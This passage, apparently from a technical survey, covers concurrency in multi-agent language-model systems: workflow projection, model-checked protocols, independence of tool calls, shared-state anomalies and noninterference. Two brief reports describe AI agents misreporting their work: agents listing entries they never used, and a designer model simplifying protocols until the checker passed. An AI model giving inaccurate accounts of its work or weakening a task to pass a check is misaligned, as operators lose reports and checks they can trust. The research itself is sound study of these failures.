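2. A local action, such as a model call, appears only in the program of the agent that performs it.
3. For two parts in sequence, each agent's program contains its version of one part followed by its version of the other.
4. For a choice or loop, the owner evaluates the condition and sends the result to every other agent that appears in any branch. Those agents wait for the result and follow the same branch.

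Each control message carries a tag that identifies the choice or loop, and ordinary messages cannot use these tags. The total size of the local programs grows at most in proportion to the size of the workflow times the number of agents.

Control messages also prevent a more common mistake. In another example, Planner writes a plan and decides whether a human Reviewer should look at it. Either way, Planner sends the plan to Executor. Orchestrator waits for Executor's result and, if there is a review, for Reviewer's critique. Review and execution can overlap, so the result may arrive first. If Orchestrator processed messages in order of arrival, it would then take the result before the critique, and the workflow could not continue as specified. With ZipperGen, Planner tells Orchestrator whether there will be a review. If there will be one, Orchestrator leaves the result in Executor's queue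 until it has read the critique.

### What the projection guarantees

Bollig and colleagues prove that the workflow and its local programs have the same complete runs once the control messages are deleted. They also prove that the local programs never deadlock, because the agents can extend every partial run to a complete one. Both results apply to every well-typed workflow, so designers don't need a separate test for realisability. The proofs have been checked in Lean.

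The proof is difficult mainly because agents don't move from one part of a workflow to the next at the same time. Executor may already be on the second part while Reviewer is still working on the first. The central lemma, called the Zipper lemma, shows that the agents can always complete the first part in a way that is consistent with what they have already done in the second.

The proof covers only runs that end, so it doesn't show that a loop will stop or that a model will respond. Bollig and colleagues don't handle calls that never return, which they leave for future work. The model also determines the content of each decision. If Planner's model wrongly decides that a plan needs no review, all agents will correctly follow that decision and skip the review.

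A small experiment shows this division of labour. Six language models had to write workflows at runtime that split an arithmetic calculation among three calculator agents. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run to produce a valid workflow. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right answer. The other four mishandled a special rule for division by zero. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced a valid workflow, so ZipperGen ran none of theirs. All six models are now old, and the experiment is too small to rank them, but a newer model could still write a valid workflow that calculates the wrong thing.

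ZipperGen fixes the communication model. Each agent has a separate, unbounded FIFO queue to every other agent, and the proof relies on this. With one mailbox per agent, Executor's result could block the critique, as in the fixed-order protocol. With delivery in any order, "stop" could overtake "continue", and B would then leave the coin-toss loop too early.

The control messages can also break a rule about forbidden dependencies. Suppose Scanner must work without knowing the test result, and Tester uses that result to choose between branches of the workflow. If Scanner appears in one of the branches, even for an unrelated action, Tester has to send Scanner the decision. The test and Scanner's action may be concurrent in the workflow, but in the running team the test happens before the action. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it compares runs only after deleting the control messages.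 Required dependencies are safe, since extra messages can only add to the happens-before relation. For forbidden dependencies, operators have to check the local programs as well as the workflow.

### TraceFix repairs protocols with counterexamples

ZipperGen needs someone, or some model, to write the workflow in its language. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, start from a description of the task in ordinary language and let a language model design the protocol. A model checker, a program that searches all possible runs for errors, then finds the mistakes. The process has five steps:

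1. The model lists the agents, the locks and other shared resources, and the channels between agents, with the labels that messages on each channel may have. This list is the topology.
2. The model writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a language for describing concurrent algorithms. Where an agent will have to make a decision, the program lists all the options.
3. The model checker TLC tries every order of steps and every decision, with at most three messages waiting in each channel by default.
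4. If TLC finds an error, it returns the exact sequence of steps that led there. The model uses this counterexample to repair the programs, and TLC checks them again.
5. Each agent receives its verified program as part of its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request outside the topology.

TLC checks for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, and locks or unread messages left over at the end. It doesn't check whether the agents do the task well.

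In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The data analyst had finished after answering one request from each researcher. The reviewer then asked a researcher for a revision, and the researcher requested new data from the analyst. The researcher waited for the data, the reviewer for the revised section, and the editor for the reviewer's approval. In the repaired version, the analyst keeps answering until every researcher has finished. After the same kind of repair to the reviewer's program, TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding an error.

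Xia and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks from 16 scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the designer. TLC accepted 30 protocols on the first attempt and the rest after one to four repairs. The nine tasks in which agents shared only locks and sent no messages all passed on the first attempt, so messages were the main source of difficulty. Twenty of the 29 repair attempts dealt with deadlocks. In seven of the deadlocks, an agent committed to waiting for one particular message before checking which message had arrived, which is close to the mistake in the fixed-order protocol.

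### Whether verified protocols help real agents

Xia and colleagues then had language models carry out the 48 tasks in simulated environments. They compared four ways to run the agents, using two models, three levels of injected tool failures and three repetitions, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for the stronger model, GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs in each row.

| How the agents ran | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
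|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Same kind of prompt, without topology checks | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol or locks | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. The mediator prevented these problems best, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed, so fewer than half of its runs met all objectives. The monitor left the agents free to work around the failure. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated teams and by about 33 points for the other two.

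The chat-room agents also lacked locks and dedicated channels, so this comparison doesn't show how much the verification itself contributed. To isolate its effect, Xia and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 15 tasks. For each task, they compared a protocol that had passed TLC with one that had failed, using the same monitor for both. Across 270 runs, the share that ended in deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% with the failed protocols to 14.1% with the verified ones, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The benefit was greatest when tools failed, because retries put agents in situations that never arise in a smooth run.

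Verified protocols still got stuck in 14.1% of runs because the monitor checks that each message uses a permitted channel and label, but not that the agent sends it at the right point in its program. The agents get the order of steps only from the prompt, and they sometimes depart from it. Xia and colleagues suggest having the monitor track each agent's position in its program, which would close this gap.

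Some repairs also made a protocol less faithful to its task. When TLC ran out of time, the model sometimes simplified retries or choices until the check finished. The result was correct for the simplified protocol, but the real agents could still face the situations it left out. In the 15-task comparison, verification clearly helped with protocols that had failed because of a deadlock, but had mixed results for those that had timed out.

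TraceFix fixes the list of channels, the labels on each channel, FIFO delivery within each channel and a limit on the number of waiting messages. It also gives the agents exclusive locks, a simple form of joint action. To see whether the limit hid errors, Xia and colleagues tested five tasks with many channels at limits of three, five and seven. Four tasks passed at every limit, and the fifth ran out of time at all three.

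If the operators replace the channels with mailboxes, the earlier verification no longer applies, because realisability can be lost even under a stricter delivery model. They would have to describe the new delivery in PlusCal and run TLC again. The rerun should be quick, since the final check took less than a minute for each of the 48 tasks.

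## When actions assumed to be independent are not

The operators of the four-agent team declared the test and the scan independent but have not checked whether they are. Two agents that never exchange a message can still affect each other through a shared file, account or server.

### The commutation test

Two actions a and b are independent if they meet two conditions in every state that the system can reach:

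1. Neither enables or disables the other. If a is possible, then b is possible before a exactly when it is possible after a, and the same holds with a and b exchanged.
2. If both are possible, a followed by b leads to the same state as b followed by a.

These conditions justify the swap rule. Suppose a log contains a directly followed by b. By the first condition, b was already possible before a, and a is still possible after b, so the agents could have done b first and then a. By the second condition, that order leads to the same state, so the rest of the log can still follow. Every log of the trace is therefore possible, and all of them end in the same state.

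The "state" has to include everything that a later action can depend on. That includes files, databases and what each agent has seen, because the results of an agent's tool calls shape its later choices. If the scan returns a different report when the test runs first, the two actions are dependent, even if neither changes a file. Operators can ignore differences that nothing depends on, such as timestamps in a file that nobody reads.

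### Comparing footprints

Nobody can try two actions in every reachable state, so the usual shortcut is to compare their footprints. The footprint of an action a consists of the set of things it reads, R(a), and the set of things it writes, W(a). Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, count two tool calls as conflicting if either writes something in the other's footprint. The calls a and b are therefore free of conflict if

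W(a) ∩ (R(b) ∪ W(b)) = ∅ and W(b) ∩ (R(a) ∪ W(a)) = ∅.

In that case, neither a nor b reads anything the other changes, so each returns the same result and writes the same values in either order. They also write to different places, so neither overwrites the other. To cover the first condition of the commutation test, the read set has to include whatever determines whether an action is possible, such as a permission or an account balance.

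The shortcut is cautious. Two calls that each add 1 to the same counter conflict, although the total is the same in either order.

A common mistake is to compare only the writes and treat two actions as independent whenever W(a) ∩ W(b) = ∅. Lê's two operations set x to y + 2 and y to y + 1. They write different variables, but the final value of x depends on which runs first. Teams of coding agents often rely on this weaker comparison. According to Lyu and colleagues, Claude Code's agent teams are told to work on separate sets of files. This stops agents from overwriting each other's work, but one agent can still rely on a file that another is about to change.

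### A file that Tester and Scanner share

Suppose the project has a dependency file that specifies which version of a library the code uses. After Editor's latest edit, the file specifies version 1. Tester changes this to version 2, the newest version the tests pass with. Scanner changes it to version 3, the oldest version without a known vulnerability.

| Log | Version deployed | Problem |
|---|---|---|
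| e t s d | 3 | The tests fail with this version. |
| e s t d | 2 | This version has a known vulnerability. |

Both logs comply with the deployment rule, and the operators' declaration puts them in the same trace. But t and s write to the same file, and the last write wins. The effect on what the operators can conclude is mixed:

| What the operators may rely on | Still true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
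| All logs of a trace get the same verdict. | Yes | Trace closure depends on the rule and the declared relation, and the file appears in neither. |
| All logs of a trace end in the same state. | No | The library version depends on which agent wrote last. |
| What happens in one run also happens in its reorderings. | No | A program that works after e s t d may crash after e t s d. |
| Every log of a trace is a possible run. | Not always | If Editor reacts to the version in the file, a different order can lead to different next steps. |
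| Without t → s, the test did not influence the scan. | No | Scanner may have read the version that Tester chose. |
| With t → d, Deployer could have learned of the test. | Yes | Information did pass along the declared channels. |

Checking that the rule is trace-closed does not reveal the problem to the operators, because the rule is trace-closed whether or not the independence relation includes the pair (t, s). The problem causes errors when they use one run to draw conclusions about others. A model checker that saves time by exploring only one order of independent actions will find one of the two faulty deployments and miss the other. A predictive monitor can report a violation in a reordering that the agents could never produce.

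The false report about influence matters if Scanner has to work without knowing the test result. When Scanner finds version 2 in the file, it can infer that the tests pass with that version. But if the operators' list of channels omits the file, a check for this forbidden dependency misses it.

The operators have to correct both the independence relation and the list of channels, because the two are declared separately. If they only remove (t, s) from the relation, the two actions are ordered in every trace, but happens-before gains no arrow. If they only add the file to the list of channels, happens-before gains an arrow when Scanner reads what Tester wrote, but the swap rule still lets t and s change places.

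A gate that compares fingerprints of the code at each test, scan and deployment would detect the changed version if the fingerprint covers the dependency file. It would then block every deployment, because each check undoes the other's result. The operators have to decide who may choose the version, because no rule about the order of t and s can settle that.

### The canary built from a bad image

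Lyu and colleagues measured a similar failure on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. Each service runs from an image, a packaged version of its program. One agent, here called Repairer, had to find every service with a faulty image and restore the correct one. A second agent, Releaser, had to prepare a canary for a service called "geo". A canary is an extra copy of a service that receives a small share of traffic before a full release.

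The run went as follows:

1. A faulty rollout had left three services, including geo, on a bad image.
2. Repairer listed the services on the cluster and found these three.
3. After 4.5 seconds, Releaser read geo's image, which was still the bad one.
4. After 6.1 seconds, Releaser created the canary with the same image.
5. After 8.2 seconds, Repairer restored the correct image on the three services it had found.

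Both agents reported success. Repairer's final check even listed the canary, but Repairer judged it outside the task. The canary had no running copies yet, so it raised no alarm. It would have started serving users from the bad image at the next release.

A concurrent run is serialisable if running the agents one after another in some order would give the same outcome. This run is not serialisable, because either order would leave the canary with the correct image. If Repairer goes first, Releaser copies the correct image. If Releaser goes first, Repairer finds the canary and fixes it along with the other three services.

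The reason is a cycle. When one agent reads something and another then overwrites it, the reader has to come first in any serial order that explains the run, because it saw the old value. Here this happened twice, in opposite directions:

```
Repairer ──── reads the list of services, then Releaser adds to it ────▶ Releaser
Releaser ──── reads geo's image, then Repairer replaces it ────────────▶ Repairer
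```

Repairer would have to come before Releaser and Releaser before Repairer, so no serial order fits.

Traces give the same answer, but only with the right independence relation. Let l be the listing, f the fix, r the reading of geo's image and c the creation of the canary. The log is l r c f. Repairer changed existing services and Releaser created a new one, so if we compared only writes, we would treat each agent's actions as independent of the other's. The trace would then contain l f r c, in which Repairer finishes before Releaser starts, and the run would look serialisable. If we compare full footprints, l and c are dependent, and so are r and f. The trace then contains neither serial log, l f r c or r c l f, so a correct relation lets us detect the failure, though it doesn't prevent it.

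The comparison also has to treat the list of services as something an agent can read, and creating a service as a write to that list. The canary did not exist when Repairer made its list, so a footprint made up only of individual services could not have included it.

Every read in this run returned the value that was current at the time, and Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted the same way. They built ten pairs of tasks like this one and ran each pair ten times without coordination. Only 13% of the runs ended in a correct state. They chose the pairs to conflict, so this figure doesn't show how often ordinary tasks conflict.

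### Five kinds of anomaly

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, June 2026) describes five ways agents with shared state can go wrong. In Khan's model, an agent reads from shared memory and a list of available tools, generates its output, and then writes. Generating the output takes seconds or minutes, and other agents can act during that time.

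| Anomaly | Short history |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads the date of a trip, 14 June, and starts to draft a flight booking. Another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent books a flight for 14 June. |
| Phantom tool | An agent sees two tools and plans to call the first. Someone removes that tool. The agent calls it anyway. |
| Causal cascade | Planner writes a plan, and Executor acts on it. A supervisor then retracts the plan, but Executor's result stays in place. |
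| Tool-effect reordering | An agent issues two writes, first x and then y. The write to y takes effect first. |
| Split view | The memory has two copies. One agent reads the new value from the main copy, while another finds nothing in a copy that has not caught up. |

Khan acknowledges that these are related to well-known database anomalies. For the first four, a model checker found example histories with at most two agents. Split view needs several copies of the memory, so Khan analyses it in a separate model.

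Stale generation requires only one agent to read a value that another agent then overwrites, whereas this happens twice in the canary case. A run with stale generation can therefore still be serialisable. In the flight example, the outcome is the same as if the first agent had booked the flight before the date changed. Someone has to rebook in both cases, so the problem may be that no agent is responsible for rebooking. Checking that every read was accurate doesn't help either, because the date was correct when the agent read it.

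Removing a tool disables any later call to it, so the phantom tool violates the first condition of the commutation test. An agent's footprint has to include the list of tools, which is easy to forget because the list isn't part of the data.

In a causal cascade, undoing one action does not commute with another agent's read, so their order affects the outcome. If the supervisor retracts the plan before Executor reads it, Executor never acts on it. To limit the damage from a later retraction, operators need to know which actions depended on the retracted one, and they will miss some if the happens-before relation lacks a link. Khan ran 600 sessions with three models, and the supervisor retracted the plan in 120 of them. Without protection, Executor's result survived in all 120, which was inevitable because Executor had always read the plan before it was retracted. Retraction rates varied widely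 between supervisor models. Claude Haiku 4.5 retracted no plans, while Llama 3.2 retracted 44.5%.

How common such anomalies are depends mostly on what the agents share. In six scenarios modelled on published examples for agent frameworks, Khan found stale generation in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 without one. Khan also found none in 600 recorded runs from a public collection of multi-agent failures, but few of those runs contained a shared value that one agent read and another later changed. Khan could not convert the other half of the collection into a usable format.

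### Two faults in released software

LangGraph is a framework for building agents out of steps that share a state. By default, each field of the state keeps only the last value written. In May 2026 a user of deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, reported that the to-do list was visible during a run but vanished at the end. A later step had returned an update with an empty to-do field, which replaced the accumulated list without an error message.

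Khan reproduced this lost update with deer-flow's own code. Two to-do items disappeared under the default setting, and both survived once the field had a function to merge new values with old ones. Khan doesn't count the bug as stale generation in the strict sense, since the definition requires a particular timing of reads and writes. The mistake was about the footprint of the later step, which seemed unrelated to the list but wrote to it. The repair had a similar problem, because another component had declared the same field with a different type. The merging function therefore caused a new error, and removing it brought the old bug back.

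Letta, a system in which agents can share a block of memory, lost updates when agents acted at the same time. In each of six rounds, four agents each added a step to a shared plan, and 18 of the 24 additions were lost. Agents can safely add lines in any order only if the tool adds each line to whatever the block contains at that moment.

The other fault Khan reproduced is a case of tool-effect reordering in LangGraph's ToolNode, which runs the tool calls from a single model turn. ToolNode starts all the calls at once, so they take effect in the order they finish. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps: create it, adapt its structure, load data, build a search index and switch on live traffic.

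| Model | Runs with several calls in one turn | Runs with a changed order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 30 | 0 |

In the 18 runs where GPT-4o mini issued all five calls together, the order changed every time. When the last step was the fastest, traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. The tools were simulated, and how often the order changed depended on their built-in delays. With equal delays, it never changed. The experiment still shows that the same application can be safe with one model and unsafe with another, because only some models put dependent calls in the same turn.

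ToolNode also returns results in the order of the calls, regardless of when their effects occur, so the conversation history showed the intended order in all 33 turns with several calls. A monitor that uses this history as its log will approve a run in which traffic started before the database existed. To detect this, the tools have to record when each effect occurs.

Other frameworks have the same default. Strands Agents' *Tool Executors* recommends running tools one at a time when a later tool depends on a side effect of an earlier one, as when an agent takes a screenshot and then emails it. In *How to specify sequential tool execution*, the developer mhgrove describes calls that ran at the same time although one needed the other's output. Running calls in parallel by default means assuming they are all independent, and the developer may not realise that there is an assumption to check.

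### Quotas, outside services and undeclared channels

Two calls can depend on each other through a resource that appears in neither of them. Suppose Tester and Scanner share an account with an outside service, which allows 100 requests an hour. As with a shared budget, the order of their requests matters only near the limit. Giving each agent its own allowance of 50 removes the dependency, but one agent will sometimes be refused while the other has requests to spare.

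A call to an outside service can also affect more than its arguments indicate. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a Kubernetes command that changes the desired configuration of a cluster. Background processes then adjust the cluster to match, and they may still be running when the call returns, so another agent can act before the change is complete. Services can also change without any call from the team, such as when a shop updates its prices. Operators can represent such a service as an additional agent whose actions are treated as dependent on every call to it.

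Any state that one agent can change and another can observe may carry information, whatever its purpose. If a failed test run stops early, it uses fewer requests than a successful one. Scanner could then infer the test result from the remaining allowance without seeing a message or file from Tester. Security researchers call this a covert channel, and it can exist even when no agent is trying to communicate. Many services report the remaining allowance with every reply, and the agent's program may pass the whole reply to the model.

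### Noninterference

Any list of the channels through which one agent can influence another may miss some. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a way to define "no influence" without such a list. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes one party as noninterfering with another if none of the first party's actions can influence what the second sees afterwards.

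Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference*, state the definition for a system that responds to each action in a fixed way. Let obs_u(α) be what agent u can observe after the log α. Let purge_u(α) be the same log without the actions of agents that must not influence u. The system is secure if, for every agent u and every log α,

obs_u(α) = obs_u(purge_u(α)).

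Suppose only Editor may influence Scanner. Purging the log e t removes Tester's action t and leaves e. Scanner finds version 1 in the dependency file after e but version 2 after e t, so Tester interferes with Scanner. The operators still need a complete account of what Scanner can observe, including error messages and remaining allowances, but they don't have to guess how information might reach what it observes.

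Noninterference and commutation are different properties, and neither implies the other:

- Suppose the test and the scan each add 1 to a usage counter that Scanner can read later. The two actions commute, but Scanner can find out that Tester has acted.
- Suppose both write to a file that only Deployer can read. The last write wins, so the actions don't commute, but neither agent influences what the other sees.

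Operators therefore need commutation to reorder actions, and noninterference to show that one agent worked without information from another.

The original definition is too strict when information may pass through an intermediary. Suppose Tester may influence Editor and Editor may influence Scanner. If Tester finds a bug and Editor fixes it, Scanner sees different code because of the test. The definition forbids this because it deletes the test, t, from the log t e, where e is Editor's fix. Haigh and Young's later version keeps an action if a chain of permitted influences could have carried its effect to the observer. It keeps t in t e but deletes it from e t, where Editor acts before the test.

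Unlike happens-before, this version distinguishes a test result that reaches Scanner only through the edited code from one that also reaches it directly. A direct channel shows up in the log e t, because Scanner can see the test result even though no edit has followed the test.

Van der Meyden found that Haigh and Young's definition still allows some information to leak. When two agents each report to Scanner through their own intermediary, Scanner may learn which agent acted first, even if neither intermediary could have known. Van der Meyden's stricter definition rules this out. Eggert and colleagues prove that, for systems with finitely many states, a program can check each of the three definitions in polynomial time, but no algorithm can check either of two further definitions by van der Meyden.

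Such a check needs a finite model of the tools and the shared state, but not of the agents. The condition covers every possible log, so it holds whatever actions the language models take.

### Randomness and tests of commutation

Language models sample their output, so a single run of t s and a single run of s t may differ for reasons unrelated to order. How serious this is depends on what the operators count as an action.

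If the actions are tool calls whose arguments are already fixed, operators can test whether two calls are independent without running a model. They save the state, make the calls in one order, restore the state, make them in the other order and compare the results. But many systems can't be saved and restored, and Lyu and colleagues give live clusters and production databases as examples. The test can also only disprove independence, because the calls may conflict in a state that nobody tried.

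If an action is a whole task, including the model's choices, the operators need many runs in each order, as they do when testing for influence. If a bad outcome never occurs in 300 runs, its true rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence.

Footprints make these statistics unnecessary. If nothing that Tester reads depends on what Scanner writes, the probabilities of Tester's outputs are the same whether or not Scanner goes first. If nothing that Scanner reads depends on what Tester writes either, the two agents write to different places, and their outputs are sampled separately, then both orders produce each outcome with the same probability. This argument holds even when randomness makes commutation harder to measure.

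It does matter for judging whether a particular stale read caused harm. Khan's definition of stale generation compares recorded values, so it applies to any recorded run, but an agent might have made the same decision with the fresh value. To find out, Khan gave agents the same prompt with the old and the new value:

| Agent's task | Cases in which the decision changed |
|---|---|
| Assign a priority to a ticket (controlled test) | 150 of 200 |
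| Review a shared document | 43 of 43 |
| Resolve a ticket, given its priority and text | 18 of 33 |
| Write a definition | 0 of 100 |

In the last three tasks, the old value was blank because another agent had not yet filled in the field. A language model judged whether the free-text decisions differed, and a human coder agreed with it in 59 of 60 cases.

Khan assumes that a model makes the same decision whenever it receives the same input. But sampled output can vary, so some of the 18 resolutions might have changed even if the value had not. Repeating each prompt with the old value would show how many changes to expect by chance. Chance variation is less of a concern for the definition writer, which had zero changes, but that result applies only to the prompt and model tested. If the operators used it to declare the read harmless, they would have to repeat the measurement whenever the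 prompt or model changed.

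## Where the independence relation comes from

Since nobody can run the commutation test in every reachable state, operators have to rely on weaker evidence to decide which actions are independent:

| Source of the relation | Dependence it can miss | Dependence it can wrongly add |
|---|---|---|
| Tool authors declare what their tools read and write. | Side effects the author forgot | Everything covered by a very broad footprint |
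| A server or tracer observes reads and writes. | Whatever bypasses the observer | Reads that the agent ignored |
| Agents report what they used. | Uses they leave out | Uses that never took place |
| Recorded runs show which order actions came in. | Conflicts in which both orders seem to work | Habits |

### Declarations by tool authors

In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool call has a declared footprint, which lists what the call reads and writes. The program that runs the calls makes a call wait if it reads or writes something an earlier call writes. Lyu and colleagues also use tools with declared footprints. The declarations are available before anything runs, but they are only as accurate as the author's knowledge of the tool.

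If nothing has been declared, a language model can use the tools' descriptions to guess which calls are independent. The prompt in *ParaAgent* (2026) asks a model whether the later of two calls needs a value or a state that the earlier one supplies. It has a separate label, "soft", for calls that often occur in a certain order even though the later one could run on its own. But two actions can conflict even when neither needs the other. For example, Tester and Scanner can each change the dependency file without the other's help, so a model that follows this prompt would probably call them independent.

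### A footprint for Bash

Declaring one footprint per tool works worst for Bash, the tool that coding agents use most, because Bash is a shell that runs whatever command it receives. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 432,510 tool calls from 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The follow-up *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026) reports that Bash accounted for 56.9% of the calls.

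A Bash command can display one line of a file, delete a directory or deploy a program. A footprint as narrow as "the project directory" would be wrong for some commands, so the footprint has to be "anything", which makes every pair of Bash calls dependent. Every rule about Bash calls then counts as trace-closed, so the relation doesn't help the operators.

Footprints therefore have to describe individual calls, but a single call can run many programs. Zhu and colleagues found that 84.2% of Claude's Bash calls combined several programs, and that a call contained 5.62 programs on average. For Codex, the figures were 28.7% and 1.53. Many of these programs only search or display files, but Python made up 3.7% of the programs in Claude's commands and 10.0% in Codex's, and a Python program's footprint depends on its code.

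*TomasuLLM* (2026) observes what a command does instead of analysing its text. A tracer records which files the command and its child processes read and change. It also records where the command looked for a file and found none, because another agent might create that file later. The tracer covers only processes on the local machine, so it does not record changes a command makes on a remote server. *TomasuLLM* also discards brief accesses to the temporary directory, which would be a mistake if Deployer looks at Tester's temporary files.

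Even complete records of reads and writes are not enough if the comparison leaves out some kinds of conflict. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) links two commands only if the later one reads something the earlier one wrote, so it doesn't link two commands that overwrite the same file, or a read and a later write to the same file. The rule in *Small agents should know what their tools do* covers two writes but not a read followed by a write. Both conflicts behind the canary with the bad image were reads followed by writes, so neither method would have found them.

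### S-Bus rebuilds reads from network traffic

*S-Bus* (Khan, May 2026) presents a server for agents that share text. The text is divided into entries, each with a version number that rises with every change. Khan defines a structural race as a run in which two agents read the same version of an entry and both save a change based on it, without reading the entry again after the first change. Anyone can check the record of requests for such a race without judging whether the resulting text makes sense.

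The formal definition covers two changes to one entry, but S-Bus also detects outdated reads of other entries. In Khan's example, four agents fix a bug in Django, a web framework. Two of them read version 3 of the database description, which specifies PostgreSQL. A third agent switches the description to SQLite, creating version 4. The first two then save a migration script and test data for the wrong database. No agent has overwritten another's work, so nothing raises an error.

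S-Bus prevents this as follows:

1. When an agent fetches an entry, the server notes the entry and its version in a list for that agent.
2. When the agent submits a change to its own entry, the server locks the shared state and compares the other versions on the list with the current ones.
3. If any of them is out of date, the server rejects the change. The agent has to fetch the entry again, revise its work and resubmit it.
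4. Otherwise, the server checks that the agent's own entry still has the expected version, and saves the change.

Khan tested these checks with 884,110 attempted changes, some through S-Bus and the rest through the databases PostgreSQL and Redis. None of the three systems accepted a change that relied on an outdated version on the agent's list. There was a conflict to reject in 427,308 of the attempts, and many of the others came from tests in which conflicts could not occur. The result shows that the checks work, but not that the lists are complete, because Khan used the same lists to define an error.

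In another experiment, four agents planned a data pipeline, with each agent writing one component and reading all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 saved changes relied on an outdated entry. With the check, none of 638 did, but the server rejected about 15 submissions for every 16 it accepted.

Many of these rejections may have been unnecessary, because an agent doesn't always use an entry it fetches. Khan did not measure whether the outdated entries made the plans worse. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, each agent again had its own entry, and a language model judged the results coherent in every run, with or without the check. When four agents wrote to the same entry, the text contradicted itself in all 90 runs with the check and in 77 of 90 without it, because resubmission preserved more of the conflicting changes.

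An up-to-date list doesn't prove that the agent used the new version. In one test, a program fetched the latest version for the agent but left the agent's text unchanged. That text then passed the check, and the final state was as corrupt as it was without any check.

### What agents report about themselves

Agents often rely on entries they read several steps earlier. Of 128,622 reads that Khan counted in coding tasks, 26.1% were fetches in the current step, and the rest referred to entries the agent had not fetched in that step. S-Bus keeps its lists for a whole session, and in a later experiment they contained 99.8% of the entries that agents reported using.

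To test how reliable such reports are, Khan had GPT-4o mini agents list the entries they used at each step. Judges then examined 400 step-entry pairs. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged that 32% of the reported uses were not genuine, while a human annotator put the figure at 49%.

The exact rate is uncertain because the judges often disagreed. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored only 0.46. The main model judge and the human scored 0.69 across all 400 pairs, and 0.93 on just the 93 pairs where both gave a clear yes or no.

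Khan's conclusion that the lists cover less than 70% of genuine reads does not follow from this over-claiming, which means only that the reports include entries the agent did not use. If only half of all reported entries are genuine, a list that contains 99.8% of the reported entries misses at most 0.4% of the genuine ones. Coverage could be much lower only if agents also use entries without reporting them, and Khan gives no figure for this. Such omissions are also more dangerous than over-claiming for operators who build an independence relation from reports, because over-claiming only adds dependence.

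A model's internal activations may be an alternative to its reports as a source of the independence relation. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen3-32B to predict whether the output of one tool call supplies an argument of a later one. Given one pair of calls with such a link and one without, the classifier ranks the linked pair higher about 87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the positions of the calls does so 79% of the time, so most of the first classifier's accuracy could come from order alone. Neither classifier covers conflicts through shared files.

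### Habit or dependency?

Suppose the operators have a hundred old logs with three actions each, and every log is t s d. There are two possible explanations:

- Dependency: Scanner needs something from the test, so the scan cannot come first.
- Habit: The scan could come first, but the orchestrator always starts the test first.

Both explanations predict exactly these logs, so more logs like them would not help tell the explanations apart. A successful run of s t d would rule out the first explanation, but the habit prevents that run, so the operators have to start the scan first themselves.

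A successful run of s t d shows only that the scan doesn't need the test. The operators also have to compare the results of the two orders, because the results can differ if both actions change the dependency file.

### BPOP infers a partial order from many logs

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, ICML, 2026) presents BPOP, a statistical method for finding the partial order behind many logs of the same task. BPOP treats each log as a linearisation of that hidden order, with occasional errors.

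At each step, let R be the set of actions still to come, and let the frontier F be those whose prerequisites are all complete. Let n(a) be the number of remaining actions that have to wait for a. BPOP assumes that the agent chooses an action a from the frontier with probability

(1 − ε) · (1 + n(a))^β / Σ (1 + n(b))^β + ε / |R|,

where the sum runs over all b in F. The agent thus prefers actions that many others are waiting for, and β determines how strongly. The small number ε allows for errors, since it gives every remaining action some chance, even outside the frontier.

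This formula is quick to compute, whereas counting all linearisations of a large partial order is infeasible. BPOP uses it to draw a large sample of partial orders that fit the logs well. By default, its output places a before b if at least a third of the sampled partial orders do.

From the hundred logs t s d, BPOP would infer that the scan depends on the test. If it does, each log has a probability close to 1. If it doesn't, t and s each have one action that depends on them, so under BPOP the test has only a one-half probability of coming first. Ten identical logs therefore shift the odds towards dependency by a factor of about 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The inference is wrong if the orchestrator runs the test first only out of habit, because the formula doesn't account for habits.

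Li and colleagues call this mistake "false causality". To avoid it, they collect logs from several language models that behave differently, and stop when new logs contain no further pairs that appear in both orders.

They tested BPOP on six cloud set-up tasks, each with 5 to 12 actions whose correct order experts had specified, and on two scientific workflows. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of inferred links that are correct with the share of correct links that the method finds. A perfect score is 1. Heuristics Miner is an established method for analysing business processes.

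| Data | BPOP | Heuristics Miner |
|---|---|---|
| Six cloud tasks | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| SRASearch, 22 actions | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Epigenomics, 41 actions | 0.79 | 0.38 |

BPOP achieves these scores only when the logs show nearly every unordered pair in both orders. The 54 logs from real agents did so for all pairs in the simplest cloud task, but for only 12.5% to 53.3% of pairs in the other five, even though they came from several models. Li and colleagues raised coverage by adding artificial logs generated from the experts' solution. At 60% coverage, the score on the cloud tasks was only 0.57.

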